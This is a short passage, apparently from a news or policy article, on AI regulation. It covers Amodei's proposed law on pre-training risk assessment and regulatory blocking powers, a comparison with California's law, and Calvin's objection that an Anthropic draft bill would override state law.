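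Amodei also proposed a law under which companies would assess their risks before training, independent testers would check them, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risks unacceptable. Mathur's account of the proposal includes no figure for an unacceptable risk. Regulators would still have much more power than under California's law, which penalises a company for breaking its own policy. Calvin, however, objects to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thinks it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.
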